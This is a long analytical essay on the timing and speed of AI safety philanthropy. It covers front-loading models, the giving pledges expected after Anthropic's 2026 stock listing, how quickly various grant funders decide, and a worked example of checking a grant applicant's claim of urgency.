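In the small model, a fund can spend any amount on any day with the same returns. Real organisations have to hire and train people. If they can double their budgets each year without wasting much, growing from $100 million to $1 billion takes more than three years. A funder who plans to spend heavily in 2030 therefore has to pay beforehand for organisations to grow enough to use the money. This is *front-loading*, spending a larger share early than an even pace would require, but here its purpose is to make later spending possible.

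Cook and Corlouer explored this in a second model, in which the funder builds up a stock of people, skills and trust and can use it up in bursts of direct work. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should use 5–10% of the stock each year, and with the later medians no more than about 3% for now. The heaviest use came after the single most likely arrival date. One commenter thought this was so strange that it might count against the model. The explanation offered was that the stock was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. This is logical, but it assumes that capacity grows by 40% a year at first.

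Learning can be a reason either to wait or to spend now. The small model leaves out what a funder learns by waiting. But a funder can learn some things only by making grants and seeing what happens, so one who saves everything learns less.

### Work that gains value near the danger

In every model so far, early research is as useful as late research, apart from some obsolescence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted this in a 2023 comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a LessWrong post about whether safety researchers should ever speed up AI. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He thought the average gap was smaller, which suggests that a few early projects had been very valuable. He expected safety research to become far more useful as the risks became more immediate, and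 thought he might later conclude that really good work had begun only once people had systems in which to study those risks.

He was discussing the pace of AI, not budgets. He reasoned that if losing a year now gave back half a year later, and later years were twice as valuable, the loss and the gain would cancel out. The figure of a tenth is an impression, not a measurement, but it matches what Ord guessed in 2014 about specific research.

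The small model's answer changes considerably if the value of work depends on how close it is to the arrival of AI. Suppose money spent now keeps its full value if AI comes within five years, but only a tenth of it if AI comes later. The second square root becomes √(0.1*x* + 1.4(1 − *x*)). At a 30% chance of early arrival, the best share to spend now drops from 100% to 13%. At a 50% chance, it is still only 47%.

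*You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that AI is automating the implementation of research faster than skills such as coming up with ideas, so people should put off large engineering projects unless they have a clear reason to start now. It compares this to the *wait calculation* in space travel, in which a ship that leaves later with a better engine overtakes one that left earlier. If a project would take 24 months starting today but six months starting a year from now, waiting would finish it six months sooner with a quarter of the labour.

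The post makes exceptions for influencing policy discussions and introducing new research agendas, because ideas take time to spread. This suggests that funders should spend at different rates on different kinds of work. They could fund training, new agendas and policy work now, and save money for large experiments, which will probably be cheaper to run next year.

How long to hold money back also depends on the forecast. Christiano was comparing work done up to 2023 with work done near the danger, and his argument supports waiting only while the danger is some way off. For anyone who accepts the 2027 forecast, money spent this winter already counts as spending near the danger, so the argument gives no reason to wait.

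## Spending ahead of an expected wave of donations

As the small model showed, a fund that expects other donors to give a lot later has reason to spend its own money sooner. AI safety funders now expect this. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees became very rich when the company went public in November 2026, and they had already promised much of their stock to charity.

### What founders, staff and foundations have promised

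Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Trading began on 19 November. All seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledges at $112 billion. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* support this figure, since 80% of the founders' roughly 1.7 billion shares would be worth about that much at $83 each.

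Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. They may use *donor-advised funds*, accounts that give a donor a tax deduction immediately and let the donor choose the recipients later. A founder could therefore fulfil the whole pledge in 2027 without any safety organisation receiving a dollar that year. The founders don't need to keep their shares to retain control of Anthropic, because they hold a majority of the votes through a separate company, and each can remain a member of it after giving away up to 98% of their stock.

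Anthropic and its employees have also made promises. The last three figures in the table come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports TechCrunch's estimates.

| Source | Approximate value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | 5% of the company's shares, in a new entity within Anthropic |
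| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Charities of each employee's choice |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion | Three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |

The fund's stake may grow by two percentage points if the share price passes about $124.50. Anthropic expects to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares in total to the "public good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. At the offer price, 20% of the company was worth about $300 billion, roughly 160 times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders together to give in 2026.

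Little of this money is available to donate yet. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have to keep most of theirs until about November 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has separately committed $25 billion without saying over how many years it will spend the money. That could mean $5 billion a year for five years or $1 billion a year for 25, and the money also has to cover life sciences and community programmes.

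### Why a coming wave could make money more valuable now

Coefficient Giving is speeding up its AI grants both because its timelines have shortened and because it thinks new donors may be coming, although it says it is "unclear how much money will materialize and when". Organisations need calendar time to grow, so Coefficient Giving considers money received today more valuable than money that arrives in two years (the *calendar-time argument*).

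Suppose an organisation has a budget of $2 million in 2026 and can double it each year without wasting much. New donors will arrive at the start of 2029. If an existing funder pays for growth until then, the organisation spends $4 million in 2027 and $8 million in 2028, and can use $16 million well in 2029. If it stays at $2 million until the new donors arrive, it can use only $4 million that year. The early growth costs an extra $8 million and lets the organisation absorb $12 million more in 2029 alone. The $8 million also pays for additional work in 2027 and 2028, which has some value even if no new donors arrive.

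Unlike in the small model, early spending here makes the later money more useful. That is a better reason to hurry, but it applies only to spending that builds capacity. For example, buying computing power for an experiment in 2027 does not help an organisation hire in 2029 unless the experiment trains or attracts staff.

Coefficient Giving has acted on the argument. It committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. It is hard to tell how much the calendar-time argument contributed to these grants, because Coefficient Giving also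 expects AI sooner than it used to and would probably have increased its spending anyway.

### The case for donors who move first

An advocate who works on AI safety communications and policy argued in May 2026 that a dollar given that year could buy things that a dollar given in 2028 could not. The advocate wanted private donors to give quickly, support new projects and accept a higher risk of failure. The advocate assumed that new large donors would start by choosing among existing organisations, so whoever paid for a project's first year would influence where far larger sums went later.

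The political part of this argument was partly right. November's midterm elections were a fixed deadline, and Anthropic's employees couldn't sell shares on the stock market until 16 days after the vote, though some had raised cash in an earlier private sale. American law also limits direct contributions to a candidate to about $7,000 per donor, so one billionaire who arrives late can't replace a thousand small donors who gave on time.

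But the advocate also thought that money arriving after the political windows of 2026 would be much less likely to affect policy. This now looks too pessimistic for policy in general. New committee chairs take over in Congress in January, and money that reaches policy groups in summer 2027 will still be in time for the 2028 campaign.

Another claim was that the large funders were too slow, with good projects often waiting three to six months for a decision. Coefficient Giving's August total suggests that the largest of them has sped up since. It also looks for people to start new organisations, through a programme called Project Tailwind, so small donors are no longer the only ones doing this. Small donors may still have an advantage with unknown founders, since the leader of Coefficient Giving's best-known new organisation was already prominent in the field.

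Small donors can also pay for work that large funders avoid. Most American AI safety money goes to charities that can offer donors a tax deduction but may do only limited lobbying. Groups that lobby without that limit can't offer the deduction, so fewer people give to them. Public campaigns can also embarrass their funders, a risk that matters more to a foundation with hundreds of other grantees than to someone giving their own money.

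These two recommendations need different arguments. A donor who funds a project's first year in the hope that Anthropic's founders will fund its tenth has to give before they do, and has to choose a project they are likely to want to fund. A campaign that no large funder will support won't receive money from the wave, so it will probably need donations as badly in 2029 as it does now, unless it has a deadline, such as a vote.

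Donors without ready cash have a few ways to act early. An Anthropic employee can borrow against shares and repay the loan after selling them. Two donors can arrange a swap in which one gives to AI safety now and the other later gives to the first donor's preferred cause. A large funder could promise to repay early backers of any project it later takes on, which would make risky first grants cheaper. The loan is the riskiest option because the employee still owes the full amount if the share price collapses.

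### How much money, and when?

The founders' pledges rose about fourfold in value between February and December 2026 because Anthropic's valuation rose, while the share of their wealth they had pledged stayed the same. At the company's February valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives their value in late October as nearly $80 billion, based on the latest private price. *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the shares then traded between $73.85 and $115.10 in their first seven days on the market and closed at $111.78 on 2 December. The pledges were worth about $100 billion at the lowest of those prices and about $151 billion at the December close.

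Further large swings in Anthropic's share price are likely. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has signed deals to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Only about 6% of its shares trade freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so the price may fall as insiders become able to sell.

Anthropic's share price may rise and fall with the need for safety funding. If AI advances quickly, the company will probably be worth more, and its founders will have more to give when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, they will have less to give, but there will also be more time to do the work. This is some comfort to anyone relying on the founders' pledges. However, the share price could also fall as the need grows. A serious accident at Anthropic, or a law that stopped it from training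 new models, would lower the price while increasing the demand for safety research or monitoring.

Even at a fixed share price, the yearly amount for AI safety could vary widely. If the founders gave 5% of $112 billion to the field over 20 years, it would receive $280 million a year. Giving 25% over five years would provide $5.6 billion a year, three times what all funders together expect to give in 2026. A small part of the pledges would be enough to transform the field, but nobody can responsibly budget for a particular sum.

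Past giving by technology executives is some reason to expect smaller donations. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few of them have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the sense of peril around AI should make these donors act more urgently. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects them to give faster than earlier generations did. Daffy works with Anthropic and benefits when Anthropic employees open accounts. Money in these accounts may stay there for years before it reaches a charity.

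### Which causes will get it?

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give to charity, and AI safety is only one of the causes they could choose. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and Anthropic has suggested that the fund might also make direct payments to particular groups. The Treasury Secretary says at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Charities working on global poverty and wild animals are also preparing to ask for money.

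However, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism. That is encouraging for safety organisations, but people's giving intentions before they can sell their shares are weak evidence of what they will give afterwards.

Donors with a stake in AI companies may also avoid funding some kinds of safety work. An Anthropic employee may be happy to fund research that makes models safer but reluctant to fund a campaign to stop companies from training them. The OpenAI Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, so the foundation is unlikely to support groups that investigate OpenAI. METR could hardly remain a credible judge of OpenAI's models if it took the foundation's money.

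This worry is reasonable, but the division isn't clear-cut. Dario Amodei helped pay for Public First's campaigns for AI regulation, so at least one founder will fund political work, though his company broadly agrees with that work. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, so the field's largest existing source of money is connected to the company too. An evaluator or campaign group that needs to be independent should be looking for other donors now, and would need them even if Anthropic had never gone public.

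### What happens to organisations that grow too early?

The organisation in the earlier example would enter 2029 with costs of $8 million a year. If the new donors didn't come and its income was still $2 million, it would have to cut three-quarters of its spending. Some of its employees would have left secure jobs to join.

In 2022, people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation was offering large grants. The money disappeared within months, leaving more people competing for roughly the same amount of funding as before. Anthropic has publicly traded shares and real revenue, so a sudden collapse like FTX's is much less likely. It is still quite possible that donations will gradually fall short of expectations, which would leave organisations unable to meet their payrolls.

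Long grants reduce this danger. Epoch's grant lasts three years, and Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research, more than $70 million, is spread over two. Both should run well past November 2027, when the founders will be free to transfer the rest of their shares. A funder could also promise in advance to cover part of any shortfall. In the example, covering the missing $6 million a year for six months would cost $3 million. If the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the donors won't appear, the promise's expected cost is $0.9 million, which is small compared with the $8 million already spent on growth.

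Organisations can choose preparations that will be useful even if the expected donations don't arrive. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised money to build a supply chain for phones that cost recipients about $15. It will need the phones even if its income grows slowly. Hiring 40 researchers is harder to justify unless the money to keep them is reasonably certain.

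### The same reasoning in other causes

Coefficient Giving has also increased its spending on global health and farm animal welfare this year, partly because it expects new donors. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. The calendar-time argument may be stronger here than in AI safety, because people will need malaria treatment and clean water whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2045. It applies less to charities that can expand quickly, though even GiveDirectly, whose work is about as easy to expand as any charity's, spent months looking for what would limit its growth.

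A grantmaker who funds alternatives to animal protein thinks preparing for the money is not enough. The grantmaker put the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more, and argued that animal welfare and global health funders had hardly considered how it would change their fields. The grantmaker saw a similar mistake in 2024, when many global health and climate funders failed to plan for a Trump victory that was about as likely as not, and then saw the US government dismantle its foreign aid agency.

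The comparison is only partly fair, because an election has a fixed date and two likely results, and funders could have written a plan for each result. Nobody knows what transformative AI would do to chicken farming. It might make cultivated meat cheap within a few years or make factory farms more efficient, and those outcomes call for different grants. One reader preferred projects that would be worthwhile whether or not transformative AI arrives early, which seems the sounder rule.

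Another reader asked why someone who believed in such short timelines would stay in animal welfare. The grantmaker agreed that people should consider moving but thought most would be less useful in AI safety, where they would be competing with people who already knew the field. This argument is less convincing for donors than for workers, because donors can move money between causes without learning a new profession.

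The two kinds of urgency can also conflict. An animal charity should train campaigners who will be at their best in 2030 if a lot of money is coming, but favour campaigns that can win by 2028 if transformative AI will arrive before the money. A charity that cites both for the same grant should explain which one the grant depends on.

### What can be checked by mid-2027

The prospectus sets out when shareholders may sell. The founders' dates below come from *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* in the Financial Express, and the employees' allowances come from Mint.

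| Date | What becomes possible | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| First results after flotation, perhaps in January | Employees can sell another 35% of their shares, after 10% on the first day | Employees' first large gifts, and how much stays in donor-advised funds |
| First-quarter results, or about 17 May at the latest | Founders can transfer up to 29% of their shares, worth about $41 billion at the offer price | Any founder's gift, its size and its recipient |
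| Any time | The Public Benefit Fund can make grants | The share that goes to AI safety |
| Any time | The OpenAI Foundation can publish a schedule | Yearly amounts, and the part set aside for safety |

After the first two openings, employees have to schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60. A charity that hears in April of a planned gift may therefore not receive the money until summer.

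In July 2026, Manifund's bulletin reported little money from newly convinced donors. If the bulletin still reports little a year later, organisations that grew in expectation of these donations should start looking for other income. Readers can check Coefficient Giving's own bet by looking at whether grantees such as Epoch have made their planned hires. If grantees have the money and still can't fill the posts, more donations won't help them much.

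If the founders have announced no donations by June, that would prove little, because they will have been free to transfer any large part of their stock for only a few weeks and must keep most of it until November. It would be more worrying if the employees had announced none, since by then they will have been able to sell nearly half their shares, and Anthropic has promised to add at least one share for every share they give away.

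## How funders decide quickly, and how they check a case for urgency

Choosing which projects to fund can take longer than a window of opportunity lasts, and AI safety funders have tried several ways to decide faster. They publish far more about how quickly they hope to answer than about how they judge an applicant's reasons for needing a quick answer.

### Coefficient Giving's 12-day grant

An older description by Open Philanthropy sets out how its staff used to investigate a grant. One person talked to the applicant, asked for documents, spoke to other people, wrote up the case and discussed it with colleagues. Larger grants got a deeper investigation.

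In spring 2026 the organisation, by then Coefficient Giving, ran a project to shorten this process. Staff now spend less time on each investigation and skip some steps, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. For example, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

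Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, but this growth doesn't show that the typical applicant waits less. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have ever made date from 2026, and one decision on a $20 million grant commits as much money as a hundred decisions on $200,000 grants.

The advocate of early giving complained in May that good projects often wait three to six months. Neither that figure nor the 12 days has much evidence behind it. Coefficient Giving chose its own example, a famous applicant, and counted from the first conversation to approval. That leaves out any time spent trying to get a conversation and any delay before payment. The advocate offered no data, and the complaint may have come too soon to reflect the spring changes. Both figures could easily be right for different applicants.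 Median waits for new and returning grantees would help resolve the disagreement, but Coefficient Giving's account doesn't include them.

Coefficient Giving's public calls had longer stated timelines. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, it promised to answer short expressions of interest within three weeks, and most applicants could expect an answer within a week. Successful applicants then filled in a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether an investigation would begin. The call set no time limit on the investigation.

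For technical research, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) allowed staff two weeks to respond to a 300-word expression of interest and two months to decide once they received a full proposal. The whole process could take about 11 weeks, plus the applicant's writing time. After the full proposal, small grants usually needed only a short video call, and staff expected to decide faster on some requests for research expenses such as computing.

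Coefficient Giving closed the governance call in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It expects to open other calls but has set no date. Decisions may therefore have become faster for people its staff approach, but a stranger with an urgent policy idea has lost the most obvious way to apply.

### Paying first and evaluating afterwards

Other funders have a separate, faster process for urgent applications. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s main 2026 round, applications were due on 22 April and recommendations followed in September. A project that can't wait that long may receive a *speculation grant* from one of about 40 people who have budgets for such grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, puts a typical budget at $400,000 and the total at about $20 million, all from Jaan Tallinn.

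Any of these "speculators" can approve a grant alone, in as little as a week, but none has to answer by a fixed date. Applicants with urgent requests must still submit the same full application as everyone else, and the fund warns that they have to provide more information to get money faster.

Evaluators in the main round then assess the project as usual, and any early funding is subtracted from the amount they recommend. If a group gets $50,000 early and the evaluators recommend $80,000, the group receives another $30,000. If they recommend only $20,000, the group keeps its $50,000.

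The evaluators' judgment at the end of the round also changes the speculator's budget. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 of it, and the evaluators later judge that grant to be as valuable as $33,000 spent on the round's best use of money. Tallinn has set aside enough to repay three times that value, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 for the next grants. At that multiplier, a budget grows whenever a grant is more than a third as valuable per dollar as the round's best use of money.

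This holds people accountable for quick decisions, but it rewards them for picking good projects, whether or not the projects were urgent. A speculator who pays in May for a project that could have waited until September scores as well as one who saves a project from collapse.

Speculation grants are a poor measure of urgency because applicants in no hurry need them too. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says that applicants must receive one to be guaranteed eligibility for a round. The round's evaluators can still admit an application without one.

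Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 round, used some of the same speculators. It promised most applicants an answer within 60 days. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, applicants who wanted a faster answer ticked a box and gave a short explanation, and evaluators who could make payments immediately looked at their applications. There was no penalty for ticking the box, but the organisers asked people to do so only if a quick answer would help them substantially.

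Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, launched a successor in 2026. The platform, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), lets several funders share applications and split the cost of projects they all like. Rounds are planned every three months, with applications due two months before the decisions. Someone who applied by 22 August could expect an answer around 22 October, but applying a day later would mean waiting until about 22 January. Payment could take another month.

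To decide faster, funders can give budgets to "direct grantors", who can pay a project right away. If the next round also funds the project, that money first refills the grantor's budget. If not, the grantor has less to give next time, unless the funder chooses to make up some of the loss. Funders can review each grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but wants most successful applicants eventually to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

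Manifund also gives individuals budgets for grants they choose on their own judgement, a practice called *regranting*. Its staff check a grant before paying it, but the choice does not need confirmation in a later round.

### Targets and measured waits

Most of these speeds are promises. The Long-Term Future Fund is unusual because its former chair published what happened to one.

The fund used to decide in three rounds a year. When it began taking applications at any time, it aimed to evaluate most within 21 days and all within 42, and urgent ones perhaps within a few days, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, according to its departing chair in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that a minority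 of applicants waited a very long time. Applicants with a deadline need to know how often that happens, which can't be worked out from the median.

The chair blamed the fund's structure for much of the delay. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers had other jobs and generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week. If there were six managers, they would have had between one and three and a half hours in total for each application that year. Accepting applications at any time had brought in good projects that other funders never saw, but part-time staff had to keep track of hundreds of separate deadlines. FTX's collapse then brought more applicants and made each decision harder.

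Average waits can also look shorter than they are when the slowest applications haven't finished yet. Partly for this reason, one count across all of EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund's parent organisation, gave a median of 15 days for applications from the previous 30 days but 20 days for those from the previous 90.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, calls quick and reliable answers one of its top priorities but declined to give a figure it couldn't yet vouch for. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund will publish measured results in a quarterly report before the end of 2026 and that the first few months will be slower.

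Public calls can be quick if the grants are small. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, with a priority deadline of 13 July 2026 and decisions planned for 28 July. The round had three reviewers and eventually drew 581 applications. If all of them had arrived by the deadline and each had one reader, every reviewer would have had to read about 13 a day. Manifund says grantees have to post public updates every quarter, so some of the checking happens after payment.

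The Alignment Project, a government funder with larger grants, used a two-stage process instead. UK AISI reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 to submit full proposals and funded 60. The short first stage spared about 700 applicants the work of a full proposal, but the rest had to wait for a second decision.

The table compares the main routes. Its three-month figure comes from *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing for a programme that supports training, events and media work.

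| Route | Time to a decision | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation | One chosen example |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical call | About 11 weeks, plus writing time | Target |
| Capacity-building grants for AI risk | Within three months for most | Target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | One week or more | No upper limit |
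| Lightcone Commons, quarterly rounds | Two to five months | Target |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | One to two weeks | Future goal |
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | 15 days from priority deadline | Target |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | 29 days | Measured median |
| Transformative AI Fund | No figure yet | Report due by end of 2026 |

### Fast money in pandemics and disasters

The US National Science Foundation offers a grant for urgent research, called RAPID. A scientist who wants to study a hurricane's damage before it is cleared first contacts a programme officer, then sends a project description of at most five pages. The scientist has to explain why the research is urgent and why RAPID is the right way to fund it. Staff can approve up to $200,000 for one year without outside reviewers. A large government agency can evidently decide quickly when it limits the size of the grant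 and considers only one kind of claim, that the data will soon disappear.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for research on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour, and the organisers at first promised a decision within 48 hours. When they later surveyed the scientists they had funded, 64% of those who answered said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant.

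That is encouraging, but the survey relied on grateful recipients and had no control group, so it can't show whether slower reviewers would have chosen better projects. Fast Grants also had an easier job than an AI safety funder. Its applicants mostly ran established university laboratories, so a reviewer could judge their past work in minutes, and nobody needed persuading that a pandemic was under way. The closest match in AI safety is probably a request for computing time from a known research group, the kind of request that Coefficient Giving said it could expedite.

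### Would money go out faster with more grantmakers?

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. In its spring 2026 recruitment, it said that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams was responsible for at least $10 million a year on average. A new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. Spending $1 billion a year would take 100 grantmakers at $10 million each, or ten at $100 million each.

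Smaller funders have the same difficulty. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says it can consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate others. Nomination saves the funder time because the experts do the first check, but it excludes researchers they don't know.

A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that when the organisation hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. One reader found this baffling, and could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each make decent use of another $10 million. The reader had sometimes worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hands out millions after a month or two of part-time investigation. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should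 stop using it if it doesn't.

The grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a mix of funders, and money from anyone except Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to beat other grants.
- Its plans grew soon after its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
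- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal.

Only the last two are about staff time. The grantmaker added that the new recruits would spend most of their time developing strategy and finding people to start organisations the field lacks. This takes far more hours per dollar than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's approach of answering applications.

That answers part of the complaint well. Giving five organisations $10 million each would use only $50 million, or 5% of a $1 billion budget. It also wouldn't create the new auditors or policy groups that Coefficient Giving thinks are missing. The reader's choice between "this works" and "stop" is too simple, because a quick look may be enough for an organisation with a long record and nearly useless for one that doesn't exist yet.

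But the reader had a point about the idle money. A grant only has to beat other current grants if there are others ready to fund. If the money would otherwise sit in the bank for a year, the funder is choosing between a fairly good grant now and a better one later. A funder who thinks a year's delay costs 15% of the money's value should make today's grant if it is at least 85% as good as the one staff would find next year.

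Coefficient Giving's later grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, both existing grantees, suggest that known organisations could absorb much more funding. Its grantmakers did examine these grants, and had encouraged some grantees to come back with bigger plans, but they must still have spent few hours per dollar. Funders can therefore move considerably faster without new staff, if they are willing to give much of the money to organisations they already know.

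The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that evaluators' time is the main constraint. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that the field has a greater need for people who notice important things others have missed and then act on them. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely know a subject deeply because they spend little time doing the work they fund. His own fund relied on part-time managers for that reason. They knew their subjects better but, judging by the measured waits, took longer to answer applicants.

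He also says that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took a disproportionate amount of time and raised legal questions that evaluators could not resolve. A funder that advertises fast decisions on unusual projects may therefore benefit more from hiring another lawyer than another grantmaker.

Some delay comes from funders repeating each other's work. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of its reasons applied to each applicant, so that the fund would know when an organisation was only waiting in a queue. Lightcone Commons tries something similar by importing applications from other funders and encouraging evaluators to share their notes. Habryka estimates that a donor needs about 50 hours per round to study the applications, 10 if they rely on the platform's evaluators, and two or three if they bring a trusted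 evaluator along. Donors who rely on evaluators save time, but they are then judging the evaluators instead of the projects.

### What funders ask about deadlines

When funders ask about timing at all, they tend to ask briefly. Before a two-month break in processing grants, *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* told people with urgent requests to "indicate your ideal decision date and explain the reason". *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* similarly advises applicants to say how time-sensitive their request is and why, and says that a decision within two weeks should then usually be possible. Lightspeed Grants asked only for a short explanation.

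Little is published on how funders weigh the answers. EA Funds said it would give priority before the break to "time-sensitive and promising" applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's chair was pushing colleagues to deal sooner with applications that looked particularly good at a glance. A deadline could apparently move a strong application up the queue, but neither statement suggests that it could get a weak one funded. A deadline didn't guarantee an answer in time either, and the fund had to change its form to warn that it "may not be able to get back to you by your stated deadline".

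Coefficient Giving's governance call lists six things its staff consider, including an applicant's record, the project's risks and its cost, but urgency isn't one of them. The closest is a preference for grantees who make good decisions "under uncertainty and/or time constraints", which describes the person rather than the project. The account of the 12-day grant doesn't cover what Tsimerman's institute would have lost if the decision had taken 60 days.

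Funders may have reasons not to publish what they count as urgent. If one announced that expiring job offers qualified, more applicants would probably report having one. But when funders call an application urgent, they could at least separate the decision about when to read it from the decision about how much evidence to require. An approaching deadline is a good reason to read an application today, but a much weaker reason to skip calling someone who has worked with the applicant.

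### One application and the five questions

Suppose a team of four applies on 4 January 2027 for $450,000 ($50,000 a month for nine months) to write methods for auditing AI companies' safety practices. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028. The team says that whatever methods auditors use first will become the standard. It also wants an answer by the end of January, because its lead author has a job offer that expires then.

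The team and the figures are invented. The funder can use the five questions for a timing claim to break the team's letter into points it can look up and one it mostly can't.

| Question | The team's answer | What the funder can check |
|---|---|---|
| What closes? | The chance to shape how auditors work | Whether the law or a state agency already prescribes the methods |
| When? | 2028 | Whether audits start or reports fall due then, and when auditors will fix their procedures |
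| By what mechanism? | The first methods become the standard | Whether audits recur, and how readily auditors change their procedures |
| Can the work be ready? | In nine months | Who is already on the team, and what they have written |
| Why not later money? | Auditors will have made their choice | Who else is writing methods, and whether later audits could adopt better ones |

The funder should be able to settle most of the first two rows in an afternoon by reading the law. The funder should also call two firms that hope to carry out the audits. If they plan to finalize their procedures in October 2027, the real deadline comes months before the legal one. If they already have their own methods and don't want others, that is a bigger problem for the project than timing.

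The claim about the mechanism is the hardest to test. Early standards often persist, but auditors who return every year have a chance to improve. The funder can ask the firms how much they usually change after a first audit, then make a guess. California's new law on registering auditors may also create another set of users for the same methods. That possibility makes the project more valuable and the Illinois date less decisive.

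The fourth question is mostly arithmetic. The table below assumes that the team can begin on the day of the decision.

| Time to decide | Work finished | Time left before 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | Mid-October 2027 | 11 weeks |
| 29 days | Early November 2027 | 8 weeks |
| 11 weeks | Late December 2027 | About a week |
| Six months | Early April 2028 | None |

A Lightcone Commons round would be too slow as well. Given its quarterly schedule, an application in January should get an answer around 22 April, so the work would finish in late January 2028 at the earliest. A faster decision would help, but even the fastest leaves little time if auditors choose in October. The team could gain more by changing its plan. It might publish a method for one part of the audit in April, such as checking whether a company ran the safety tests it had promised, and add methods for the other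 parts as it finishes them.

Under that plan, the funder could also start with a smaller grant of $100,000 for two months. In that time, the team would have to produce its first draft and find one audit firm willing to try it. If it did both, the funder would pay the other $350,000. If the funder sees a 40% chance that no firm will be interested, paying everything at once would mean spending an expected $180,000 on methods nobody uses. Starting with the smaller grant would reduce that to $40,000.

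Coefficient Giving took a similar approach on a larger scale in its governance call. It usually preferred to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then renew or "top up" the grant after seeing some success. The first $100,000 here would fit within the $10,000 to $150,000 range that EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes as typical, or within the budget of a single speculator.

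Staged payment doesn't solve the problem of the job offer, since few people would turn down a permanent post for two months' work. The funder can ask to see the offer and check whether the employer would extend the deadline. It should also ask whether another member of the team could lead the project. If the author is irreplaceable, the funder could guarantee that person's salary alone for all nine months. At $12,000 a month, the last seven months would cost $84,000, which raises the expected loss to about $74,000.

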